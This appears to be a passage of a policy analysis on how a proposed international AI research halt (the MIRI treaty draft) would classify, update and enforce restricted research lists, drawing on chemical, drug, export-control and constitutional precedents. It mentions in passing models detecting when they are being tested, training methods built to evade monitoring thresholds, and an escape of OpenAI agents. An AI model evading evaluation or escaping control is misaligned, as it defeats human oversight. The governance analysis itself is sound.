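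These findings would make a poor legal test, mainly because they concern benchmarks rather than research projects. When a benchmark correlates highly with capability, more capable models tend to do better on it, but a particular method for improving the score may not make a model more capable. Somebody might teach a small model to avoid common misconceptions without improving anything else, and a rule based on correlations would still restrict the project. A low correlation doesn't prove safety either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a useless test can also be unrelated to capability.

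The 40% line is only a rule of thumb, and one robustness test fell just above it at 45.8%. The study left out transparency research, such as work on sparse autoencoders, because that field had no well-established benchmarks. Correlations also change as models change, so a law that relied on them would need a fixed set of models, and developers would know which models were in it.

Later work shows that such correlations can be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A regulator who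 tested only a few models could easily have based a rule on a chance correlation.

The results depended as much on the choice of score as on the choice of models. One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with its score on a test of general knowledge. When the R-Judge score gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, the correlation rose to 0.71. The benchmark's official score was also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. Overall, knowledge predicted how often agents completed ordinary tasks but did not consistently predict how safely they behaved. This suggests that safety can vary independently of capability, although the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

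For a reviewer, the experiment Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed is better than a correlation across models because it measures the effect of the method itself, which a reviewer can't learn from the project's motive or a benchmark's name. Researchers would apply a safety method to one model, keep the computation fixed, and report general scores before and after. A large rise would move the project to the controlled class even if its purpose was safety. The test would miss gains that appear only at larger scale, and it can't help with a proposal because nobody has run the experiment yet.

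### Banning harmless work and passing dangerous work

Dangerous advances are presumably rare, so most of the projects that even good reviewers ban would be harmless. Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 proposals a year, of which 100 would lead to a dangerous advance. If they catch 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly ban 5% of the rest, they ban 90 dangerous projects and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of their bans are mistakes, and ten dangerous projects still go ahead. Stricter reviewers who catch 99% but wrongly ban 20% would let through only one dangerous project but ban 1,980 harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever dangerous projects are a small share of the total.

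Mistaken bans would show up as complaints, abandoned projects and researchers leaving for other fields. Some of the harm would stay hidden, because people would stop proposing anything near the boundary. Nobody could check whether a ban was right by waiting to see what the project led to. A regulator could instead have two reviewers separately assess a sample of proposals and count how often they disagreed. It could also test reviewers on old proposals whose consequences are now known, provided the proposals were too obscure for the reviewers to recognise.

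The other error, approving a project that advances general capabilities, would show up in the models' performance. Under a halt, general capabilities should stay roughly where they are, so Scher suggests having outsiders test models for unexplained gains. A gain would suggest that somebody had used more computation than the rules allow or had found a better method. Pre-registration would help investigators tell a mistake from a violation. If the method came from an approved project, the reviewers had misclassified that project, and if not, somebody had avoided review.

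This warning could come late or not at all. Evaluators cannot test a model without access to it, which a secret project would not give them. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate. The 2026 Singapore edition describes the science of evaluating frontier models as not fully mature.

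The two errors also differ in how easily a regulator can correct them. It can let a wrongly banned project resume, though the project will have lost some time and perhaps some staff, but it can't withdraw a method that people have already read. This is a reason to be lenient about small monitored experiments and strict about publication.

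## Keeping the list up to date

Reviewers can apply only the entries on the list, and AI methods change every year. A 2016 list of the most efficient training methods would not have included the transformer. Someone therefore has to be able to update the list quickly enough to keep up with new methods.

### Who does what in the MIRI draft

Researchers, organisations and member states may all ask the CTB's Research Controls division for a ruling. A change can also start inside the CTB, which may test models from declared training runs to see whether its definitions need revising. The draft by Scher and colleagues implies the following procedure:

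1. The division answers the question by interpreting an existing category or saying whether the work is controlled or banned.
2. If interpretation is not enough, the division changes a category or moves the line between the two tiers.
3. Either member of the Executive Council may veto the change.
4. Where delay poses a security risk, the Director-General may put a change into force at once. It lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it by consensus.
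5. National agencies explain the categories to researchers who work near the boundary. They also receive reports of accidental discoveries and pass them to the division.

Under steps 3 and 4, an ordinary change seems to stand unless a council member vetoes it, while an emergency change lapses unless both members approve it. The most urgent restrictions are therefore the easiest to lose, because they end if either member fails to respond.

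The draft also leaves unclear whether the definition of restricted research can be changed through the ordinary route. Article VIII lets the division modify the definition "in accordance with the process described in Article III". But Article VIII is not among the articles whose definitions Article III allows the CTB to propose changing. The next clause of Article III includes restricted research, but only for emergency changes. Article XIV, on revising the agreement, also omits Article VIII from its list, although the list begins with "such as" and so may not be exhaustive.

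The omission is probably a drafting slip. The matching article of the earlier draft, Article III in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes Article VIII among the ordinary changes. The notes to the November draft rest on the same assumption, and in its summary MIRI describes the division as the body that "owns and updates" the research restrictions. However, a government that disliked a new entry could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that the CTB may restrict research for thirty days but only the council may do so for longer. Every lasting change would then need the active consent of both the United States and China. Adding Article VIII to the list in Article III would remove the ambiguity.

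Other gaps would take more work to fill. The draft has no voting rule for the member states' representatives in the division and does not specify whether they should be scientists or diplomats. It sets no deadline for a veto. It also leaves open whether one council member could cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up, or whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on the thirty-first day.

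### How chemical and drug lists change

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The schedules took effect with the convention in 1997 and did not change until 2020. In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules. It was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union.

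Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, handled the amendment. Several governments raised the idea in April 2018 without fully realising that a member state had to formally request it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so in October. *CWC Treaty Article 15* then gave the OPCW's Director-General 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The OPCW's executive council recommended it on 14 January 2019, and it would have become final if no country had objected within 90 days.

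Russia objected on 9 April. The council had rejected a rival Russian proposal, partly because the OPCW's technical staff found that one of the proposal's five parts did not meet the criteria for the strictest schedule. Both proposals went to the yearly conference of all member states, which approved them by consensus in November after Russia dropped the disputed part. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notice that OPCW (2019) describes. Some national procedures took longer, and Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada.

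In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not yet on any schedule. Its structure combined features of several chemicals that the amendment had just added. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) had warned about such gaps in *Updating the CWC* that April. Two of the new entries covered large families of chemicals, but another covered a single compound, so a chemist could avoid it by making a close relative. The convention's general ban still made it illegal to use the unlisted agent. An AI list limited to named methods would have no such protection while officials amended it.

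Drug control is faster. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee recommends whether to control a substance, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on the recommendation. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reports that the committee met in October 2025 and recommended controlling two nitazenes, which are synthetic opioids, and one synthetic cannabinoid. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) announced that the commission agreed in March 2026. The nitazene controls began on 29 May, the day the UN Secretary-General notified governments, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). The cannabinoid comes under a different treaty, and its controls began 180 days after the notification.

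The speed comes partly from the voting rule, which requires only a simple majority to control an opioid, as the chair explained before an earlier vote recorded in CND Blog's *Item 5 implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2025). IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) argues that the March 2026 session, which controlled the three substances, also confirmed the end of the commission's tradition of consensus. The commission could keep adding drugs while its members disagreed about drug policy in general.

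It still has trouble keeping up with chemists. The 2025 vote concerned N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, and a year later the commission had to deal with a close relative, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene. UNODC listed another nitazene for the WHO committee's meeting in October 2026.

AI methods would improve during a similar process. The table shows by how much, using two of researchers' estimates of the current rate of progress. An effective halt would slow that progress.

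| Process | Time | Efficiency gain at 3-fold a year | Efficiency gain at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the MIRI draft, from issue to expiry | 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Nitazenes, from expert meeting to control | 7 months | 1.9 times | 4 times |
| Chemical schedules if nobody had objected | 12 months | 3 times | 10 times |
| Chemical schedules as it happened, from proposal to force | 20 months | 6 times | 44 times |

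### The intrusion-software entry

Updating the list quickly is also risky, because officials may get an entry wrong. The best-known example is the 2013 entry on "intrusion software" from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. These countries agree on changes to a common list by consensus, normally each December, and then put the list into their own laws. Scher calls the intrusion software entry the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

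The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carried out instructions from outside. The drafters tried to spare security researchers by leaving intrusion software itself off the list and controlling only the products for creating, delivering or operating it, and the "technology" for developing it. They also excluded debuggers and some other ordinary tools.

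These precautions were not enough, because people who defend computers do much the same work as people who attack them. To prove that a flaw in a web browser is real, a researcher writes a program that gets past the browser's protections and makes it run instructions from outside. That program fits the definition of intrusion software. An explanation of how it works could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher who sent one to a manufacturer abroad might need an export licence. Products that companies use to test their own networks by attacking them could also require a licence.

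Export controls generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, according to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. These exemptions were little help to researchers reporting unrepaired flaws. Such a report is not basic research, and the researcher does not publish it until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, in order to protect users.

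The European Union adopted the entry at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed an American version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It gave the public 60 days to comment and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. The department dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the American government asked the other members to renegotiate the entry.

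They made only minor changes that year. In December 2017, four years after adopting the entry, they exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the wording on products that operate intrusion software. The American version finally took effect in March 2022.

Before the American rule took effect, public commenters identified a problem that the drafters had missed. The emergency procedure in the MIRI draft has no comment period, and a thirty-day period would be only half as long as the American one. The case also shows that requiring consensus makes a bad entry hard to fix, even when many of the people it affects agree about what is wrong.

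The November list could cause a similar problem. It restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, but a researcher testing whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run may have to develop such a method. An exemption for authorised tests of the monitoring system would be easier to write now than after a researcher had been told to stop.

Brockmann also points out that countries interpret terms such as "specially designed" differently, so some apply the same controls more strictly than others. The MIRI draft handles this better. One international division would interpret the list, and national agencies would relay its rulings instead of making their own.

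### Public and secret lists

Researchers can use a public list to see what to avoid, but violators could also use it to learn where to look. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the chemical weapons negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of nerve agents. As a result, governments had no duty to declare Novichoks to inspectors for more than twenty years. The secret did not last that long, since a former Soviet chemist published the structures in a book about a decade before the Salisbury attack.

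The MIRI list's current wording would be of little use to violators, who already know they want to reduce the cost of training. A more specific entry would be riskier. If the CTB banned one particular way of ordering training data, readers could infer that it worked. An emergency ban would be an even stronger hint, since the Director-General would have thought it too dangerous to wait for the ordinary procedure. Someone with a few chips might be able to test the idea within days, whereas a chemist who saw a new entry in the schedules would still need ingredients, equipment and protection from poisoning.

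Researchers could not obey a completely secret list, but the list could be partly secret, as the American rules on nuclear information are. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing and making atomic weapons secret unless officials decided that publishing it would do no harm. This broad definition is public, but officials apply it using classification guides, which specify, topic by topic, which facts are secret. Many of these guides are themselves secret. The US Energy Department also publishes a list of facts it has declassified.

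Secrecy by default covers a new discovery before anyone amends a list, but it gives officials little reason to release information quickly. In December 1993 the Energy Department disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests, some of them about thirty years old. An AI regime on this model would restrict each topic in general-purpose training research until the CTB cleared it, so a slow regulator would hold up harmless work rather than let dangerous work through.

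The CTB could borrow only the division between public categories and confidential guides. A public entry might cover "methods of selecting training data that halve the computation needed", and a confidential guide for reviewers could name the methods known to do this. Researchers whose work is close to the boundary of a category could get private rulings. The CTB could also release routine updates in batches on fixed dates, so that their timing reveals less.

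The draft's procedures would make such a guide hard to protect. National agencies must share reports of accidental discoveries with the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. The CTB must also give the United States and China all the information it receives. So a researcher who reported a dangerous method would be giving it to the two governments best able to use it. The agencies could instead report only the subject and the size of the gain, and let inspectors from both countries examine the details at a secure site without taking copies. Even this might fail because, as Scher notes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

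### Experts, vetoes, expiry dates and appeals

The chemical and drug systems both give technical experts real influence but leave the final decision to governments. After the OPCW's staff found that part of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria, Russia dropped that part. In drug control, the commission votes only if WHO recommends a change, so there was no vote when WHO completed a scientific review of coca leaf and recommended keeping the existing controls. The treaties in both systems give experts criteria to apply. The MIRI draft gives experts little beyond the question of whether research would "materially advance toward ASI", so a panel's finding could look like a political opinion.

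A separate scientific panel would still be better than a division made up of national representatives. It could decide whether a method met the test and publish as much of its reasoning as security allowed. The council could then reject the finding within a fixed time. This would show whether a restriction had failed for scientific or political reasons.

Scher and colleagues defend the council's consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. A country leading in a line of research could block an entry covering that research, regardless of the scientists' findings. In the OPCW, a single objection delayed the Novichok amendment by more than seven months but could not defeat it, because the conference of member states can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The fifteen-member council in the earlier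 MIRI draft would have been quicker, since it could vote by simple majority if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours. With the minimum ten members present, six could have approved a change.

The United States and China may refuse majority voting. The council could instead keep its two members and use different rules for tightening and relaxing the list. A new restriction that the scientific panel supported would stay in force unless both members rejected it, and a relaxation would need both to agree. The danger is that the list would grow steadily and rarely shrink.

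Expiry dates could remedy that, but they work badly with a veto. If every entry lapsed after three years unless the council renewed it, either member could remove any restriction by refusing to vote. Entries for controlled research could reasonably expire, because a mistake there would usually be less serious, but a compulsory review would be safer for banned research. The draft provides for a conference of all members every three years, but at the historical rate methods could become 27 times as efficient between conferences, so the panel would have to review the list much more often.

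Researchers also need a way to challenge a decision. The draft lets them ask the division to change a category, but the same division would have made the original decision. Its dispute procedure is for member states, so a laboratory would have to persuade its government to take up the case. An appeal to different reviewers, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days, would be fairer. A banned project should stay suspended during the appeal, because nobody can withdraw a published method.

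### One discovery followed through the procedure

Suppose the November draft is in force in 2029. A Canadian university group is training a small model to recognise crop diseases, which the exemption for applications allows. On 1 March a student finds that a new way of ordering the training data cuts the computation needed by a factor of three. The group tries it on ordinary text, and it works there too.

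On 5 March the group reports the result to the Canadian agency, which passes it to the Research Controls division. Staff repeat the experiment with larger models and find that the saving rises to a factor of five. With that saving, 16 H100s could match a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than five months instead of two years. On 14 March the Director-General bans research on the method and any close variant, and national agencies inform the laboratories most likely to be affected.

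The United States wants to make the ban permanent. China supports a narrower version because one of its medical projects uses a related technique. They are still negotiating on 13 April, when the thirty-day emergency ban lapses.

The Canadian group's work probably remains restricted under the general entry, because its method still "dramatically" reduces computation. But the decision that placed the method in the banned tier has expired, and the draft has no default tier, so the method now has no tier. The division could classify it again by the ordinary route, if Article III allows that, but China could veto the decision.

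Under the earlier MIRI draft, the larger council could have decided the matter by majority vote before the ban expired. A system like drug control would have sent the method to an expert committee in October 2029 and to a vote in March 2030, with controls starting around the end of May. The chemical weapons procedure would have taken until about March 2030 if no one objected, or until November 2030 with delays like those in the Novichok case, by which time the student who found the method might well have moved to another laboratory.

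## Enforcing the list in national law

An entry on the CTB's list would bind researchers only through national law, which the November draft leaves each government to write. The student who found a better way to order training data, for example, could keep experimenting until Canadian law forbade it.

### The duties of a national agency

Article IX requires a national agency to keep in touch with researchers near the boundary, receive reports of accidental discoveries, and impose penalties. The penalties should be proportionate to the violation but heavy enough to deter, and the government must pass any laws this requires. The government may create a new agency or give the work to an existing one. The earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website gives the agency the same duties.

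The fewer researchers who count as working close to restricted research, the easier it is for officials to keep in touch with them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A hundred officials could each get to know 50 of the 5,000 technical staff, and could send notices to the 70,000 conference attendees. Everyone else, probably including a student working on crop diseases, would have to rely on published rules and on warnings from employers and universities.

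Article VIII's ban on assistance covers funding, teaching and publishing, as well as hosting or supervising banned research, supplying chips or controlled tools for it, and bringing collaborators together. This is meant to stop a project from escaping the ban by spreading across borders. In the drafters' example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

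The wording on assistance is addressed to governments, so a private lecturer or cloud company would commit an offence only if national law created one. That law would have to specify how much a helper must know to be guilty. A cloud company can't tell what most of its customers are studying, so a fair rule would punish it only for helping knowingly or for ignoring a notice from the agency. Lecturers would need an exemption for methods that were already public when an entry took effect. Without one, they might have to stop teaching material their students could find in a library.

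### Funding conditions and publication rules

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. Funding conditions are the mildest tool, because a government can refuse to pay for research without making it illegal. Under American law, the government has wide freedom to choose what it funds, but much less freedom to use a grant to control what the recipient says with money from other sources. A university might therefore accept a federal grant for medical AI and use a private donation to study more efficient training.

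A more serious limitation of grant conditions is that frontier companies spend their own money and their investors'. The conditions would mainly affect academics, who have much less computing power. Restricting private investment would require an outright ban on funding the work, with penalties.

Publication rules could require researchers to submit papers for review or leave out certain details. The nearest American tool is the secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid a patent applicant to disclose, publish or even use the invention. These orders depend on a patent application, so they would not cover a researcher who posted a new training method online without applying for a patent.

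### Licences and export controls

A licence lets work go ahead on conditions, so it is a natural tool for controlled research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law would treat restrictions on AI research, describes how regulators already license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Those regulators can test a design or a product, whereas an agency licensing AI research would often have only a plan to judge.

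The United States has two main sets of export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical information, and until 1996 they also covered encryption software. Separate Commerce Department rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, which is known as a "deemed export". A professor in Boston might need a licence to share such technology with a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory.

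An export control list can treat an AI algorithm as software or as technology, but neither set of rules fits well. "Technology" roughly means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. SIPRI explains that controls on technology apply only if the information is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A basic machine-learning algorithm has so many uses that it would usually fail this test, even if somebody used it to build a controlled model.

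The usual exemptions for basic research and public information are a further obstacle to enforcing a research list. A company may need a licence to send an unpublished method abroad, but it can generally publish the method without one, even though publishing spreads it further. The exemptions make sense for export law, because requiring a licence to send a foreign colleague something that anyone can read achieves very little, and most AI algorithms are already openly shared. SIPRI also warns that controlling every widely useful model and dataset would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

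Enforcement is difficult too. Officials rarely see an algorithm leave the country, so they rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may also not realise that they are exporters.

### Criminal law

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to the law a list would need. Its category of secret information, Restricted Data, covers nuclear material and nuclear energy as well as weapons. Such information is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Disclosing it is a crime if the person who does so has reason to believe the information will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

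| American tool | What it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | Disclosure, publication and sometimes use |
| Arms-traffic rules | Military items and related technical data | Export without a licence |
| Deemed-export rule | Technology on the Commerce Department's list | Sharing with foreign nationals without a licence |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy | Disclosure |

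Apart from secrecy orders, which can stop an inventor from using an invention, these tools restrict who may learn about a discovery but don't stop anyone from making it. None of them would clearly have stopped an American student from discovering a better training method and posting it online. A ban on conducting research goes further, because it would apply even to someone who ran an experiment alone and never mentioned the result.

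Simply adding AI to the Atomic Energy Act would not solve this, because the Act's disclosure offence is meant to protect the United States from foreign nations. A list based on a treaty with China would be meant to keep dangerous methods from everyone, including Americans.

Member states would set their own penalties. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe and point to the fines and prison terms in the 1946 version of the Act. They also raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. Both 2026 bills provide for long prison terms. For lesser violations, such as failing to register a controlled project, a fine or suspension would be more proportionate.

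Prosecutors might also hesitate to seek the harshest penalties. Mark and Scher note that American officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline, because a public trial could reveal more secrets. In an AI case, prosecutors might have to explain in court why a method was dangerous, and that explanation could help someone reproduce it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The main test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the US Energy Department an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The department decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, and the government sued when the magazine refused to remove that part. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'*, written during the case, that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified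 the information or leaked it. The information only had to meet the Act's definition, and the magazine had to publish it with the required knowledge.

In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the restricted parts of its article while the case continued. The judge accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner by avoiding approaches that don't work. The judge reasoned that a mistaken order would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which no later ruling could put right. The judge concluded that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

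The magazine asked the judge to reconsider in June, arguing that the secret was already public. Two government reports containing important parts of it had by mistake been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the order. It held that an official error had not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent press articles were too speculative to count.

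Then another newspaper printed a letter about the bomb's design, and the government dropped the case. In October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without ruling on the merits (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive published the article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009).

One trial judge issued a temporary order and found the Act clear enough "as applied to this case". The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

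The judge's argument about saving time fits AI quite well. A paper on training methods could save a well-equipped laboratory months of failed experiments, even though it would not let a reader build a superintelligence at home. But the evidence of danger would be much weaker. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives a government more to cite, but it falls far short of demonstrating destruction on that scale.

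Distinguishing speculation from authoritative information would also be less useful for AI, because guesses about training methods are much easier to test than guesses about hydrogen bombs.

### Bernstein and Junger

The courts in the encryption disputes of the 1990s ruled more narrowly than accounts sometimes suggest, and did not establish a right to publish all computer code.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued over the arms-traffic rules, which treated encryption software like a weapon. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the history of the case. In 1996 a federal trial judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. Later that year the judge found the licensing system unconstitutional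 because it lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The government then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and in 1997 the judge found those rules unconstitutional too.

In May 1999 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one, holding that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on it. According to the Internet Library, one judge in the majority saw merit in the dissent and thought the case might be suitable for the Supreme Court.

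The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew this panel opinion less than five months later, on 30 September, when it agreed in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, but lawyers still cite its reasoning.

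Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department said four of the five programs came under its export rules. It also said Junger could freely export a printed book chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A trial court decided that encryption source code was not expressive enough for constitutional protection.

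In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That holding still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether Junger could challenge the amended version. It also said that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural".

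Later courts have often upheld restrictions on code because of what the code does. Mark and Scher cite cases about software that defeats copy protection, simulates nuclear reactors or helps people make guns with 3D printers. In some of these cases the courts did not have to decide whether the software was speech.

### How a research list would fare in an American court

Recent scholarship agrees more about papers and readable code than about trained models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect a model's parameters, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which introduces their study, describes the study as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

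Other authors focus on what AI models write. TechFreedom argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that the public has a right to receive information whoever or whatever produced it. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) also thinks many outputs are protected, but reports that the first court to face the question declined to answer it at an early stage, and the case then settled. This debate would affect a research list mainly if an AI system wrote the restricted paper.

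The table applies Mark and Scher's account of the law to four kinds of rule.

| Rule | What the government would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| A limit on computation, whatever the research is about | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |
| A ban on teaching listed methods | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| A licence to publish controlled research | Clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and good reason for each refusal |
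| An order forbidding publication of a particular result | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

Licensing would work badly under the November draft because it lacks a test for the two tiers, a deadline for replies and a way for individuals to appeal. An American statute could add all three, but the courts would then review decisions based on a list that only the CTB could change.

The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is more encouraging for supporters of a list. The court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful subjects such as international law, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A law against advising a known banned project might survive on similar reasoning. A general lecture or published paper is different because the speaker or writer is not working with a particular dangerous group.

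Courts have given much less guidance on whether the Constitution protects research itself. The legal scholar Barry McDonald describes a debate that began with genetic engineering. Some scholars argued that the First Amendment protects research because nobody can report a discovery without first making it. Others replied that the Supreme Court's decisions did not support this. If the second view is right, forbidding a large training experiment could be legally easier than forbidding a paper about it. The Commerce Department could regulate the chips and electricity that the experiment uses, but a researcher doing purely theoretical work would have a much stronger claim to protection.

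Restricting publication may be the gentler way to limit research, but in the United States it is also the restriction courts are most likely to strike down. This complicates the advice to start with publication. Funding conditions and limits on experiments would be legally safer first steps.

### The need for a new statute

An American president probably could not create the system by executive order. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to classify AI research. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its 2023 order on AI, is mainly for securing supplies.

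Even with a statute, ordinary rulemaking would be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment normally takes another 30 to 60 days, and the final review can take up to 90 more. Not counting the time to write the rule, that is up to eight months, or about a year if a complex rule needs 180 days of comment. One of the CTB's thirty-day emergency entries could lapse before the first review ended.

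Congress could avoid this by exempting urgent changes from White House review. The law on rulemaking also lets agencies skip public comment for military and foreign affairs, or when they have good cause. Using these exceptions would let the United States adopt entries in time, but it would remove the stage at which outsiders found the mistakes in the intrusion-software rule.

### Accidental discoveries

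The November draft requires a secure reporting system but gives researchers no protection from punishment for what they report. If the experiment itself might be a crime, an American researcher could invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refuse to describe it. Researchers in other countries might delete the results. Automatic immunity for prompt and honest reports would remove much of this problem. It should not cover someone who deliberately ran a banned experiment and called the result an accident, so pre-registered plans would be useful evidence of what the researcher intended.

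Containment has to begin before the report reaches the agency, because a student who found a dangerous method might already have discussed it with a supervisor, stored the code on a commercial server and shown a graph at a group meeting. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the US government's procedures for classified information that ends up on an unapproved computer. Staff would need to find and secure the copies and ask everyone who had seen the result to keep it confidential.

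Those procedures work best on government employees and contractors, who have accepted secrecy rules in advance, which university researchers usually haven't. In the United States, an official order to keep quiet would probably be a prior restraint, like the order against The Progressive, and the government would have to justify it in court within days. Making confidentiality a condition of registering any project near the boundary would be more reliable, though it would miss discoveries made in unrelated fields.

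### European and Chinese law

European law protects scientific research more explicitly than the American Constitution does. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint, and the German constitution guarantees the freedom of research and teaching. These protections cover experiments as well as papers. But the Charter allows limits that have a basis in law, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. The German constitution allows limits only to protect something else of constitutional importance, such as human life.

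Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 already makes it a crime to create human embryos for research, punishable by up to three years in prison. A German court would therefore be unlikely to reject a ban on AI research in principle. It would consider whether the danger was serious and whether monitoring would have been enough, so a controlled tier would be easier to defend than a banned one. The EU would still need new legislation, since its AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

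The Chinese constitution also mentions the freedom to do scientific research, in Article 47, but Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms against the interests of the state or society. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the constitution, so a lawsuit like Bernstein's would be unlikely to succeed. The government could build on its state-secrets law, which covers science and technology, and on its catalogue of restricted exports.

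China, however, has had to fill gaps in its criminal law after an incident exposed them. When the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, no offence specifically covered the experiment, and a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. An amendment that took effect in 2021 made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. A ban on AI research would need its offences defined in law before the research took place.

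China could probably adopt and enforce a list faster than the United States or Germany, but a Chinese researcher would find it harder to overturn a mistaken classification. Foreign governments would have few open court cases to study. A secrecy order could stop a banned project or hide one that the state wanted to continue.

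## Checking compliance between countries

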